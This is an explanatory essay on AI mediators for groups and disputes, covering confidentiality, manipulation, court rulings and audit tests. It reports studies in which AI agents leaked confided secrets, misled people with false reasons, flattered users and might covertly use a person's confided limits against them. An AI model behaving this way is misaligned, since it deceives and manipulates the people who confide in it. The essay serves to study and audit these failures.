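Personalisation may also affect candor. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked AI models for advice on five consecutive days. Some models adapted to the user based on earlier conversations or a questionnaire, and the people who used them came to differ from the others in how they sought advice and shared information. People who suspect that a mediator will use their limits against them also have a reason to misstate those limits, as they would to an opponent in a negotiation.

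### Telling influence from manipulation

People are supposed to change their minds when they deliberate, so a change of opinion after a private interview with an AI isn't by itself evidence of manipulation. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) collects three signs that influence has become harmful: it favours one political side, it has no connection with the truth, or it deceives people or bypasses their ability to reason.

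These signs are hard to measure directly, so the paper compares AI's influence with that of a process many people already accept. In a deliberative poll, a representative sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts with opposing views. Organisers survey the participants' opinions before and after. If conversations with an AI move opinions in roughly the same direction, that is some reason to think the AI's influence is benign, and the comparison doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which policies are right.

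Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six models, either about a group of policies or, as a control, about travel. The study used 65 policy proposals from four earlier deliberative polls, and the researchers instructed the models to discuss the policies without arguing for a side. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain it in the AI conversations, a pattern that did not appear among people who had talked about travel. The six models had similar effects on opinion, even though users liked some much better than others.

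However, the AI conversations did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together, as the polls had. Hewitt and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the models were telling users what they wanted to hear, which people with opposing views are less likely to do. If an AI mediator interviews each member alone, the members could likewise finish their interviews as far apart as they started.

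Like the Habermas Machine's test for bias, this benchmark is better at detecting a general slant than a slant on one question. A model could follow the polls on most of the 65 proposals and still push users the wrong way on the one that mattered to its developer. An AI could also move opinion in the same direction as a poll by worse means, such as false claims. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that matching a poll's results doesn't prove that opinions changed for the same reasons. They also warn against training models to match the polls, since an AI with better information might rightly disagree with one.

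The library's managers have no poll about their roof for comparison, but they could ask whether the facilitator would still influence people if everyone knew how it was doing so. Ivan might still accept $45,000 for the roof after hearing that the repair costs exactly that, since the cost is a reason he can consider for himself. He would probably object if he heard that the facilitator had chosen the figure because it was the most he would tolerate, so that tactic works only while he doesn't know about it.

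Groups can't apply this test to influence they never notice, and one group will rarely have enough evidence to notice it. Suppose the share going to an option usually varies by about 15 points (one standard deviation) from one discussion to the next. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 5.5 points, someone would need to compare about 120 discussions that had the facilitator with 120 that didn't. A committee that met once a month would need 20 years to hold that many. A company that runs thousands of meetings could make the comparison in a week, but it might not want to publish the results.

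An outside auditor could test the facilitator with less effort. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so auditors can look for it there. They could replay the library discussion many times with the roof and the evenings swapped, and check whether the facilitator still favoured the roof. They would need to check its wording, whom it prompted and when it stayed silent, because each question to Ruth can look reasonable even if the facilitator questions her more often than Ivan.

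## Who else learns what was said in confidence

A facilitator can use a private limit or worry without revealing it, but it can also reveal the secret by accident. Even if it never does, a copy of the conversation usually stays on somebody's computer.

Suppose the five managers of a housing charity are deciding whether to renew a builder's contract. Helen, the director, brought the builder in and sets everyone's pay. Omar, who keeps the accounts, privately tells the AI mediator, "The builder asked me in March to pay two invoices early because it couldn't cover wages." Omar wants the group to be careful, but doesn't want Helen to know who raised the problem.

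The mediator might mention the early payments when Helen asks why the renewal is taking so long, or include them in the group summary. The AI company and the charity may both keep logs of the interview. If the builder later sues, its lawyers could ask a court for those logs. Helen might also read "one member is worried about the builder's finances" and immediately think of Omar.

### When the model gives it away

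To test for leaks, researchers usually give a model a secret, put it in a conversation where the secret would be useful, and check what a reader could work out. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati et al., 2025) set up 200 negotiations, each among three to seven AI agents representing different people. The agents had ten rounds to agree on a proposal. The secrets mattered to the outcome, so an agent couldn't ignore them. The researchers then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to judge whether each transcript gave the secrets away.

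A full leak states the secret, while a partial leak reveals some of it or hints at it. In one example, a chairman secretly expects a personal donation if a project gets funding. Saying that the project would help "my financial and career trajectory" is a partial leak. For Omar, a hint could be as bad as a full leak, because "check whether the builder can pay its staff" would tell Helen nearly everything.

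Juneja and colleagues ran the negotiations in two ways. In one, they listed each agent's secrets in its instructions and told it not to reveal them (told secrets). In the other, they gave the agent the same information but left it to work out what was sensitive (untold secrets).

| Share of secrets leaked | Told: partial | Told: full | Untold: partial | Untold: full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.0% | 5.0% | 25.0% | 10.1% |
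| Claude Opus 4.1 | 21.5% | 10.1% | 25.2% | 10.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22.0% | 10.5% | 28.0% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.5% | 10.2% | 45.0% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4 | 48.0% | 8.0% | 48.8% | 12.6% |

Listing the secrets for the models reduced leaks only modestly. GPT-5 improved most, with its total leak rate falling from 35.1% to 25.0%. The paper's abstract gives 35.1% as GPT-5's leak rate when told what was secret, but the detailed results don't support that. Most leaks were hints, which a model can give without classing them as a breach of the instruction.

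Models from 2026 can keep confidences much better when the instruction is strict. In *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026), AI agents assigned four employees to two tasks. Two employees had privately said they would not work with a colleague because of harassment, and the agent chairing the discussion kept asking for reasons. Across seven current open-weight models, 71% of agents revealed the preference when nobody had mentioned confidentiality. A general instruction to keep private matters private cut this to 29%, and a strong, specific one cut it to 1%.

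If a mediator leaked something in only 1% of meetings, a committee that met 50 times would still have about a 40% chance of at least one leak. The strong instruction also worked mainly for the kind of secret it described. In the same private messages, one employee had admitted being unprepared for one of the tasks, and 16% of agents still passed that on.

Agents that kept the secret often misled people instead. With the general instruction, 107 of the 135 agents that tried to avoid the colleague gave a false or misleading reason. In a further test, adding an instruction never to lie made little difference, with 64 of 100 agents misleading others compared with 66 without it. A mediator can avoid misleading people more easily, because it has no task of its own to win and can decline to explain. But it should decline every time, because if it refuses only when somebody has confided something,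 Helen can infer from a refusal that somebody has.

When agents revealed the preference, it was often because they had checked their message for names but not for what a reader could infer. A mediator that made the same mistake would remove Omar's name from the summary but leave in the invoices, which could still identify him.

Taraz and colleagues tested only one scenario, and each agent worked for one person. A mediator works for everyone, which is closer to the setup Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*. They had one assistant guard information such as a salary database while several people asked about it. Some had permission, and others tried tricks such as falsely claiming to have it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 out of 100 for protecting the information but only 60.4 for helping people who were entitled to it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet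 5 scored 91.1 and 84.1. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 98.1 and 92.9, so a model can protect information well and still help the people entitled to it.

However, protection often weakened as the conversation went on. Claude Sonnet 5's score fell from 99.7 after one round to 91.1 after ten. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) found that leaks increased by up to three times when two agents exchanged six turns instead of one, although it covered only small and mid-sized models. Helen may therefore learn more by asking the mediator the same question five times than by asking once.

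Having several readers also makes confidences harder to keep. If five members each confide three things, the mediator must keep each of 15 secrets from four people, which makes 60 combinations. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) compared replies to one colleague with replies to a whole work group. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 leaked private information in 14.2% of the one-to-one replies and 26.7% of the group replies, even though its instructions specified who shouldn't receive it.

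When GPT-5.5 wasn't told whom to keep private information from, it leaked some in 49.0% of group conversations. Strict privacy instructions reduced this to 9.3%, but the share of replies that used the person's preferences also fell, from 82.0% to 65.8%. That trade-off would be bad for Omar if it meant the mediator never mentioned the builder.

### What stays in the logs

Stored logs can expose what a participant said in the interview, even if the AI mediator never repeats it. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) compares how long the main AI companies stored conversations as of autumn 2025. Anthropic had just extended storage for consumer users from 30 days to five years, unless they opted out of having their chats used for training. If a user rated a reply with a thumbs up or down, Anthropic could keep the related conversation for up to ten years. OpenAI kept even ChatGPT's "temporary"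 chats for up to 30 days.

Business customers could get agreements under which the AI company stored nothing. Such an agreement protects Omar from the AI company but not from the charity. A mediator that remembers what people said last month must keep a record somewhere, and if the charity is the customer, Helen may control that record.

Mediators made up of several AI agents create more copies of what people say. One agent might interview Omar and send notes to another that writes the summary. *AgentLeak* (2026) tested such systems, using older models such as GPT-4o. The leakage rate in final outputs was 27.2%, lower than the 43.2% for a single agent, but it rose to 68.9% when messages between agents and the agents' shared memory were also counted. Someone who checked only the summary would think the system was safer than it was.

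Companies also can't always delete what they have promised to delete. In May 2025, a federal court hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve consumer conversations and those sent through its API, which developers use to build products such as mediators on OpenAI's models. The order included conversations that users had deleted, but exempted customers with agreements to store nothing. OpenAI no longer had to preserve new conversations after September 26, 2025, but it still had to keep some of those it had already saved. The court later ordered it to give the newspapers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Removing the name from a conversation like Omar's would still leave the builder, the month and the two invoices.

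### What a court can demand

Human mediators can offer some legal protection. Under the Uniform Mediation Act, which about a dozen US states have adopted, people who take part in a mediation can generally refuse to reveal in court what they said there, and can stop others from revealing it. Exceptions include threats of violence. Professional standards also forbid mediators to pass on what a party told them privately unless that party agrees.

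The act defines a mediator as "an individual", which normally means a human being, so an AI mediator working alone might not qualify. An ordinary management meeting probably isn't a mediation anyway, so even a human facilitator might not be able to promise Omar this protection. But a human who took no notes would leave much less for a court to demand.

American courts have begun to rule on whether conversations with AI are privileged, but the disputes have concerned legal advice and preparation for lawsuits. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff in New York let prosecutors use a criminal defendant's exchanges with Claude. During a search of the defendant's home, the FBI had seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges, according to HSF Kramer's *New York Court Finds That Client Chats With Claude Are Not Privileged* (2026). Rakoff knew of no earlier case on the question.

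O'Melveny's *S.D.N.Y. First-of-its-Kind Ruling* (2026) gives two of the reasons for the ruling. Attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential talks with a lawyer, did not apply because the defendant's chats with the consumer version of Claude were not confidential. The work product doctrine, which covers material prepared for a lawsuit, did not apply because no lawyer had told the defendant to write them. Claude is also not an attorney, and Rakoff thought that alone was enough to defeat the privilege claim, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Defendant's Own AI Legal Research Isn't Protected by Attorney-Client Privilege* (2026) reports.

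Other courts have been more protective. In Warner v. Gilbarco, a Michigan court let a woman representing herself keep her AI-assisted preparation private. It reasoned that AI platforms are "tools, not persons", so using one does not disclose anything to an opponent, as Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* explains. Mintz's *Three Courts, No Consensus* (2026) describes a similar result in Morgan v. V2X. A Texas court went further and held that a consultation with ChatGPT in a commercial dispute was privileged, according to Amiram Gil's Hebrew article *Did You Consult AI Before Going to a Lawyer?* (2026).

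Even the more protective rulings would probably not help Omar. If the mediator is only a tool, talking to it is like writing a note to oneself, and a court can usually demand a private note that has nothing to do with a lawyer or a lawsuit. The New York ruling that the chats were not confidential is more worrying, because the same argument could apply to a mediator built on a consumer chatbot. OpenAI made a related argument in August 2026, when it asked a judge to dismiss a privacy suit, arguing that its terms told users it might disclose their prompts to third parties (MediaPost, *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit*, 2026).

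### Recognising who wrote it

Helen might recognise an author by their writing, without seeing a log. People have habits of spelling, punctuation and phrasing that they barely notice. In the 1960s, the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used the frequency of small words to work out who had written disputed Federalist essays. Alexander Hamilton, for example, often used "upon", while James Madison hardly ever did. Such comparisons work best with long texts, but a director who has read Omar's emails for years might recognise a single phrase.

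As with the relay, rewording hides most of these habits but not a fact that only one member knew. Suppose only Omar of the five saw the request for early payment, but Lena, who supervises the repairs, has heard subcontractors complain that the builder pays late. Helen knows she didn't raise the concern, and at first thinks everyone else who could have raised it is equally likely to have done so.

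| What the summary says | Who could have raised it | Chance it was Omar |
|---|---|---|
| The builder asked for early payment of two March invoices to cover wages. | Omar | 100% |
| In spring, the contractor needed its money ahead of schedule to pay staff. | Omar | 100% |
| The builder may be short of cash. | Omar, Lena | 50% |
| Could we see the builder's accounts before we renew? | Omar, Lena, Priya, Tom | 25% |

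The second version shares hardly any words with the first but protects Omar no better. The last protects him best, but it leaves out the reason for asking, so Helen may see no point in it. The mediator could avoid this problem by suggesting that all five look at the charity's payment records. They would then see the early payments for themselves, without relying on what Omar said.

Combining harmless remarks can also identify someone. Suppose the summary says that one member worries about the builder's cash and also finds the new invoicing software slow. Either Omar or Lena could have made the first remark, but if only Omar and Priya use the software, only Omar could have made both. A mediator should therefore avoid showing that two remarks came from the same person.

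Language models are good at putting such clues together. Mireshghallah and Li describe a ChatGPT search that found the name of someone's cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code. Li, Xiao and Li (2026), in *Disclose with Care*, warn that AI agents with web search have made it easier to identify people from interview transcripts. In an earlier test, Tianshi Li used widely available models to link six of 24 published interviews with scientists to particular pieces of research. Helen has only four colleagues to consider, whereas those scientists could have been almost anyone in their fields.

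### Protections and their gaps

Research on AI privacy has mostly focused on other problems. Mireshghallah and Li reviewed 1,322 papers from 2016 to 2025 and found that 92% dealt with leaks of training data or with cryptographic protection for chats. Fewer than 8% covered leaks by AI agents, the inference of personal facts, or the gathering of scattered information about someone. Still, a mediator's designers can choose from several protections.

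| Protection | What it does for Omar | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate conversations | The model that talks to Helen never receives his interview. | Whatever the model that writes the summary includes |
| Data minimisation | The mediator keeps "wants to see the accounts" and discards the rest. | The part it keeps, and the full interview until it discards it |
| Deletion | Thieves and courts have less time to get the interview. | Backups, copies that others have made, and anything a court has ordered the company to keep |
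| Secure hardware | The processor keeps the conversation encrypted in memory, so the company running the server can't easily read it. | The mediator's replies, and any logs it saves elsewhere |
| Approval before sharing | He can change or withdraw a sentence before the group sees it. | Clues he doesn't notice |

Separate conversations are the most reliable protection against Helen's persistent questions, because a model can't reveal something it never received. But a group statement has to draw on what several people said. Omar could approve one sentence, and the system could pass only that sentence to the model that writes the statement.

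Running the mediator on the charity's own computer would keep the interview from the AI company. But it might increase leaks to colleagues, because a small organisation would probably use a small model. In Ruzzetti and colleagues' tests, all five small open-weight models leaked in more than half of the group conversations.

Approval helps only if people can tell what might identify them. Li and colleagues had a chatbot interview 188 people about using AI in job interviews. Afterwards, one group could not edit their transcripts, another could edit them freely, and a third could edit them with an AI that suggested vaguer wording or placeholders for identifying details. The AI's suggestions led people to remove 41% of details such as names, dates and employers. People who edited without help ended up with 2.6% more of these details, partly because some added information.

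The quality of the answers did not drop significantly. But people who had revealed the most identifying details removed 36% of them, compared with 62% for those who had revealed the fewest. A tool like this would probably offer to change Omar's "March" to "spring" but miss that only one person in the charity handles invoices.

The experiment gives no sign that being able to edit made people more forthcoming. Those who could edit knew this before the interview, so any extra candor should have shown up in their original answers. The published figures imply that people in the AI-assisted group originally gave about 0.18 identifying details per message, compared with about 0.25 among people who couldn't edit. The difference may be due to chance, or knowing that an AI would check for sensitive details may have made people more careful.

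But names and dates are a poor measure of candor, since someone can leave out an employer's name and still admit to misleading that employer. The interview also asked whether people had hidden their use of AI, and comparing how many in each group admitted it would show more directly whether control over the transcript made them more candid.

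## What a mediator needs in order to deserve candor

Omar has only the mediator's word that it won't tell Helen about the invoices. People who confide in human mediators are in much the same position, and the profession has responded with codes of conduct. In the United States, the American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution share one, *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005). It has no legal force unless a court or regulator adopts it, but it gives the parties an idea of what to expect.

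The code starts with self-determination, which means the parties make free and informed choices about both the process and the outcome. They can choose their mediator and can leave. Impartiality means "freedom from favoritism, bias or prejudice", and a mediator who can't be impartial must withdraw. A mediator also can't pass on private disclosures without consent, even "indirectly", so a summary could break the confidentiality rule even if it didn't name Omar.

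Under the code, mediators also shouldn't accept a fee that depends on the result, and they mustn't undermine the parties' free choice for the sake of a higher settlement rate. An AI mediator doesn't charge by result, but its developers train it to score well on some measure. If they reward it whenever people accept its proposals, it has much the same incentive as a human mediator paid per settlement. Anyone choosing an AI mediator should therefore ask what its developers rewarded in training.

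Self-determination is hard to achieve at work, where the employer usually picks the mediator. The Virginia Judicial System's *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence* advises mediators to disclose the technology they use, get everyone's informed consent and let people opt out. But a junior employee who opts out may attract the boss's attention. To have a real choice, employees would need an alternative that is just as private, such as sending comments to a human outside the organisation.

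### Seven properties and how to test them

An AI mediator needs the qualities in the code, plus some that matter less for a human mediator who meets two parties in person and doesn't count votes.

| Property | What it means | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping confidences | Nobody learns or can infer what a person said in private unless that person agreed to share it. | The boss works out who objected. |
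| Representing people faithfully | Each person would accept the mediator's account of their view as their own. | A firm objection reaches the group as a mild question. |
| Impartiality | The mediator treats a position the same way whoever holds it, and has no preferred outcome. | The more fluent writer gets the better deal. |
| Not manipulating | The mediator influences people only in ways that would still work if they knew about them. | A proposal gives someone exactly the minimum they had confided. |
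| Honesty about its role | People know that it is an AI, what it is for, who runs it and who can read what they say. It tells them nothing it knows to be false. | People confide in an interviewer that reports to management. |
| Rewarding sincere input | People can't expect to do better by lying. | Everyone learns to exaggerate. |
| Openness to correction | People can find and fix the mediator's mistakes about them. | An error becomes the group's official position. |

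Suppose Dana and Luis own a café and disagree about how to divide next year's profit. Dana put up the money, Luis works longer hours, and each wants 60%. An AI mediator interviews them separately, then proposes 55% for Dana and 45% for Luis.

To test impartiality, an auditor can swap the two names throughout the interviews and run the mediator again. Luis is now the investor, so he should get the 55%. If Dana still gets it, the mediator is responding to her name. The auditor can also swap the order of the interviews or the two people's writing styles. One swap is weak evidence, because a language model's answers vary from run to run. If its proposals typically vary by 5 percentage points (one standard deviation), the auditor needs about 100 runs each way for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point bias. These runs cost little with software, but a human mediator couldn't repeat the test because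 they would remember the first case.

A mediator could pass this test perfectly and still always value money over work. An even split wouldn't prove it impartial either. The American Arbitration Association's *Avoiding Misleading Mediator Communications* says that a proposal away from the midpoint can be just as neutral, provided the mediator presents it as a realistic result that both sides might accept for their own reasons. To find out whether the mediator favours investors, an auditor could give it many disputes in which an outside panel thought the two claims equally strong, though the result would only be as reliable as the panel's judgement.

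A similar comparison can test whether the mediator keeps confidences. The auditor writes two versions of Dana's interview that differ only in whether she admits she would accept 50%. People who see only what the mediator told Luis then guess which version the mediator was given. If it gave nothing away, they should be right about half the time, and 60 or more correct guesses out of 100 would happen by luck less than 3% of the time. But a useful mediator has to act on some of what people tell it. If Dana needs money in January for a tax bill, a proposal to pay her in January hints at that need. The fair standard is that anything she asked it to keep private should make no detectable difference to what Luis sees.

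To check whether the mediator represents Dana faithfully, we can have it predict how she would rank several proposals and then let her rank them. This is a better test than asking her to approve its account of her views, which she may do because the account flatters her. Tessler and colleagues argue that such predictions should be reasonably accurate for everyone, and equally so. A high average can hide unequal accuracy. If a system predicts 90% of fluent writers' choices and 60% of other people's, and four-fifths of the group are fluent writers, its overall accuracy is 84%. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the system could ask people more questions when its predictions of their preferences are uncertain, or account for that uncertainty when it combines everyone's rankings.

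Manipulation is harder to detect. The mediator could explain its proposal to Dana and Luis and let them decide again, but a model's explanation of its own choice may be wrong. Suppose Luis had confided that he would accept as little as 45%. An auditor should delete that remark and run the mediator again. If his share rises to 50%, the mediator was using the remark against him, whatever reason it gave.

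A researcher can test whether a mediator is honest about its role by asking people, before they confide anything, who can read the interview and whether they think the mediator is on their side. The American Bar Association addressed this kind of confusion in an October 2025 ethics opinion for lawyers who mediate, *A Lawyer's Duties to Avoid Misleading Communications*. These lawyers must tell parties who have no lawyer that the mediator doesn't represent them. They also shouldn't say a settlement is in a party's best interest, because the party may mistake this for advice from their own lawyer. A chatbot that has just spent ten minutes sympathising with Luis could easily give him the impression that it is on his side.

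The opinion also holds lawyers to a higher standard of truthfulness when they mediate than when they negotiate for a client. In 2006 the association had said that mediators shouldn't have to be more truthful than negotiators. Under the newer opinion, a negotiator may bluff about what the client would accept, but a mediator may not call something the other side's best offer while knowing it isn't, because people are less guarded with someone neutral. A mediator can still pass on a party's bluff but mustn't vouch for it. Suppose Dana privately admits that she would take 50% and then asks the AI to tell Luis she will never go below 55%. The AI can report that Dana says so, but it can't add that she seems to mean it. Auditors could set up this situation and see what the AI writes.

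Researchers can test whether a mediator rewards sincerity by taking a recorded session, replacing one person's input with an exaggerated version, and checking whether the new result suits that person's true views better. Given Gibbard's theorem, they will probably find some lies that help, so the useful figures are how often exaggeration works and how much the person gains. Tessler and colleagues call for attack tests of this kind. An AI could search for such lies much faster than a person could, which would help auditors, but participants could use an AI for the same purpose.

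Finally, an auditor can test openness to correction by planting a mistake. The auditor has the mediator tell Dana that she wants to sell the café, which she doesn't, and checks whether she notices, whether she can fix it, and whether fixing it changes the proposal. An edit button isn't enough, since few people on the HABERMOLT website ever used theirs.

### When the properties conflict

A mediator that blurs what people tell it can make honesty advantageous, as it did in the laboratory games, but it can't disclose everything. The laboratory mediators published their rule and kept the individual messages secret, and a real mediator could do the same. It could also fix its random numbers before the talks start and let an auditor use them afterwards to check that it had followed the published odds.

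A mediator can obfuscate without lying, through what it proposes and what it leaves out. For example, it can propose an even split to a strong party and a weak one without making any claim about the strength of either, but it would be lying if it told them that their cases were equally good. Randomly altered messages are harder to judge. Although a published rule discloses the alterations, some of the laboratory players seemed to take the messages at face value. I would count such messages as misleading unless the mediator had explained the rule in plain words and checked that people understood it.

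The relay conflicts with honesty more directly. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that posting the junior's objection as the AI's own gives up authenticity and attribution for anonymity, and the juniors didn't feel safer. The relay also falls short of what the American Bar Association expects of lawyers who mediate. They may pass on a party's statement only if they make clear where it came from and that it isn't their own opinion.

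An honest relay could announce at the start that some of its comments come from members and some are its own, and that it won't say which. The seniors would know how the system worked, and the junior could still deny having written any particular comment. The seniors might also listen more carefully, since any objection could be a colleague's. But a senior could ask the junior outright, "Did you write any of these?", and the junior would have to admit it, lie or refuse to answer.

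Anonymity also lets people make accusations without having to answer for them. Suppose a manager at Omar's charity privately tells the mediator that the builder paid for Helen's holiday. If the mediator passes this on without a name, Helen can't question her accuser, who faces no consequences if the accusation is false. An argument about the builder's contract doesn't need a named source, because anyone can read the contract and see whether it has a penalty for late work. The mediator could pass on arguments anonymously but refuse to pass on an accusation unless the group can check it or the accuser agrees to be named. This would stop some malicious rumours, but it would also suppress some true accusations from people who have no documents to support them.

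The mediator could instead keep the author's name sealed and reveal it only in circumstances it has announced in advance, such as a threat of violence. That would make people more accountable, but it requires a record linking each message to its author, which a hacker or a court could obtain.

Pleasing people can also conflict with being straight with them. Developers often train language models on users' ratings, and people tend to like being told that they are right. In separate interviews, neither person hears what the mediator tells the other. The mediator can tell Dana that investors deserve a reward for their risk, then tell Luis that the café would close without his long hours. Both remarks are defensible, and both people enjoy their interviews, but each now expects the mediator to take their side. Hewitt and colleagues suspected the models in their study of similar flattery.

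Auditors can check for flattery by asking the mediator to assess the same argument in both interviews. The mediator may reasonably be more tactful with the person who made the argument, but its verdict should be the same. Developers could also stop rewarding immediate approval and instead ask people a month later whether they still stand by the deal, or have outsiders rate both interviews side by side. Using invented disputes for those ratings would avoid showing real confidences to strangers.

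### Whose side the mediator is on

Patients and clients have to tell doctors and lawyers sensitive things to get help, so the law requires those professionals to be loyal to them. In 2016 the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed similar duties for digital companies that collect personal information, and called such companies information fiduciaries. Yang and Nyarko apply the term to their AI mediator, which owes duties to both sides of a deal.

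In 2019, Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to treating online companies as "information fiduciaries", arguing that a company can't be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. They feared that the label would do little except delay regulation that would change how such companies are structured. An AI mediator's developer could face this conflict too. Employers would probably pay extra for a monthly report on which teams are unhappy. Shareholders would want the developer to sell it, against the wishes of the employees who had confided in the mediator.

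Andrew Tuch replied in 2021 that fiduciary law routinely covers people who owe duties to several parties. He also argued that Khan and Pozen had confused a firm's duties with those of its managers. For example, a company that manages family trusts owes loyalty to the families, while its directors owe duties to the company and its shareholders. Those duties don't entitle the directors to raise profits by cheating the families.

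I think Tuch is right that the duties can coexist in law, but a company may not honour them when breaking them is profitable and hard to detect. Omar can't sue over a leak he never hears about. Yang and Nyarko argue that the objection matters less for their mediator, because it serves two people in a single transaction and doesn't make money from their information. That is true of a university experiment, but a product that an employer pays for and uses every month is much more like the companies that worried Khan and Pozen.

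A mediator also can't seek the best deal for each opponent as it could for a single client, because every extra percentage point for Dana comes from Luis. It can accept a narrower duty never to use what someone confides to leave them worse off than if they had kept quiet. This duty goes further than confidentiality, since it would also stop a facilitator from using Ivan's limit against him in the library's budget meeting.

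Even this duty needs an exception. Suppose Luis confides that he works fewer hours than he has claimed. A fair proposal would give him less, so a mediator that protected him completely would have to ignore a relevant fact. If it didn't protect him, he would be better off keeping quiet. A reasonable compromise would be to protect what people say about their limits and worries, but not the facts their claims depend on. The mediator would have to explain this before Luis said anything, and people would then probably admit such facts less often.

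### Trust, and what could justify it

People decide what to say based on whether they believe the mediator will behave well. That trust can be misplaced, as it was when a person secretly controlled the virtual interviewer. Tessler and colleagues report that people saw the Habermas Machine's statements as more impartial than those of human mediators. This shows that people trusted the machine, but showing that it was trustworthy would take a test like the name swap.

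A rise in candor is good only if the mediator deserves it. Researchers could accurately tell people that one mediator often leaks secrets and another rarely does, then measure how much people confide in each. If people told both the same amount, their candor wouldn't show whether a mediator was safe.

People can check the mediator's rule for combining opinions if the developer publishes it. Suppose five people rate two drafts from 0 to 10. Four give draft A a 9 and the fifth gives it a 1, while all five give draft B a 6. Adding up the ratings favours A, by 37 points to 30. A rule based only on the lowest rating favours B. Tessler and colleagues note that a predecessor of the Habermas Machine was tested with rules ranging between these two. Someone who expects to be the lone objector would want to know which rule applies before deciding whether to speak up.

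Anyone with the rule and the rankings can recount the vote, but a correct count doesn't help if the Habermas Machine has predicted the rankings wrongly. A newer general-purpose model won't necessarily predict better. The machine's small, dated model predicted rankings better than a large, state-of-the-art one because its developers had trained it on people's actual rankings, and the larger model hadn't had that training.

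Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people these predictions so that they can correct them. Each person should see only their own, since a predicted ranking reveals an opinion. Corrections would help people whom the model misunderstands, but they would also make gaming easier, because someone who wanted to exaggerate could enter a false ranking directly, without having to guess which paragraph would produce it. Checking 16 drafts would also take time, so the system might show only those the result depended on.

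One proposal for large groups is to work in stages. A thousand residents would form 100 tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table. It would then combine those statements in clusters of ten, and combine the ten results into a final statement. Each of the 111 statements would draw on ten people's opinions or ten earlier statements, few enough for a person to read in a few minutes. A resident could follow their own view to the final statement by checking three of them.

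Grouping in stages could also distort the result. If each statement simply followed the majority, six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters, or 216 people out of 1,000, could determine the final statement. A view held by two people at every table might also disappear at the first stage, although 200 residents shared it. Assigning people to tables at random would make the first problem unlikely but wouldn't solve the second. The machine's statements usually give minorities some weight, which should help, but Tessler and colleagues say the whole approach still needs testing.

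Outside auditors could run all the tests above on invented disputes, without reading real interviews. They would need to test the exact version of the mediator in use, including its instructions, because adding a single sentence could make it favour one side. Professional standards may give them a starting point. UMass Amherst (2026) describes new guidance for mediators, arbitrators and judges on using AI, which builds on standards for online dispute resolution that the International Organization for Standardization adopted in 2025. The guidance is for practitioners, so someone would still have to test the AI mediator itself.

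Developers already run one relevant kind of test. Anthropic gives a model pairs of requests on political topics, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, and compares the answers. A model scores poorly if, for example, it defends one position at length and gives the other a single sentence. According to Fortune (2025), the scores in November 2025 were 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 94% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. In an April 2026 update on election safeguards, Anthropic reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

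Anthropic designed the test and used it to grade its own product against competitors, though it published the method and data so that others could repeat it. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that the company also conceded there is no agreed definition of political bias or way to measure it. Small differences between the top scores therefore don't mean much. A low score would be a good reason not to let a model mediate a political discussion, but a high score is less informative because the test compares separate answers to written requests. It doesn't show whom the model would call on in a meeting, or whether it would side with Dana or Luis.

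### What European law requires

Annex III of the European Union's AI Act (2024) lists uses of AI that the Act treats as high-risk. They include helping judges interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and similar uses in alternative dispute resolution (settling disputes outside court). High-risk systems must meet requirements such as documentation and human oversight.

Few of the mediators in this field of research would count as high risk under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), which are not binding. The intended user must be a dispute resolution body, such as an arbitration institution or a mediation centre, in proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties. The system must also be meant to help that body with the facts and the law. The outcome needs to bind only one side, as when a consumer may reject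 a decision but the trader may not. A voluntary agreement usually has no such legal effect, so an AI that helps people reach one would normally fall outside the category. But parties can sometimes have a court make their agreement enforceable, so the Commission wants case-by-case checks.

The high-risk rules do not yet apply to these uses. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026) moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The Act as a whole will take full effect in 2028.

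For consumer disputes, 2025 changes to a separate EU directive add protections that apply whether or not the AI counts as high-risk. Dispute resolution bodies must tell people when automated tools influence a decision about their case, and people can ask for a human to review the outcome. A hiring committee's mediator would fall outside the dispute resolution rules, but it might still count as high-risk under another entry in Annex III, which covers AI for recruitment and for decisions about promotion.

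The AI Act's transparency duties, which are meant to help people recognise when they are dealing with an AI, have applied since 2 August 2026 (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia*). Lee and colleagues' relay would probably meet this particular requirement, because it labelled every message it posted as coming from an AI.
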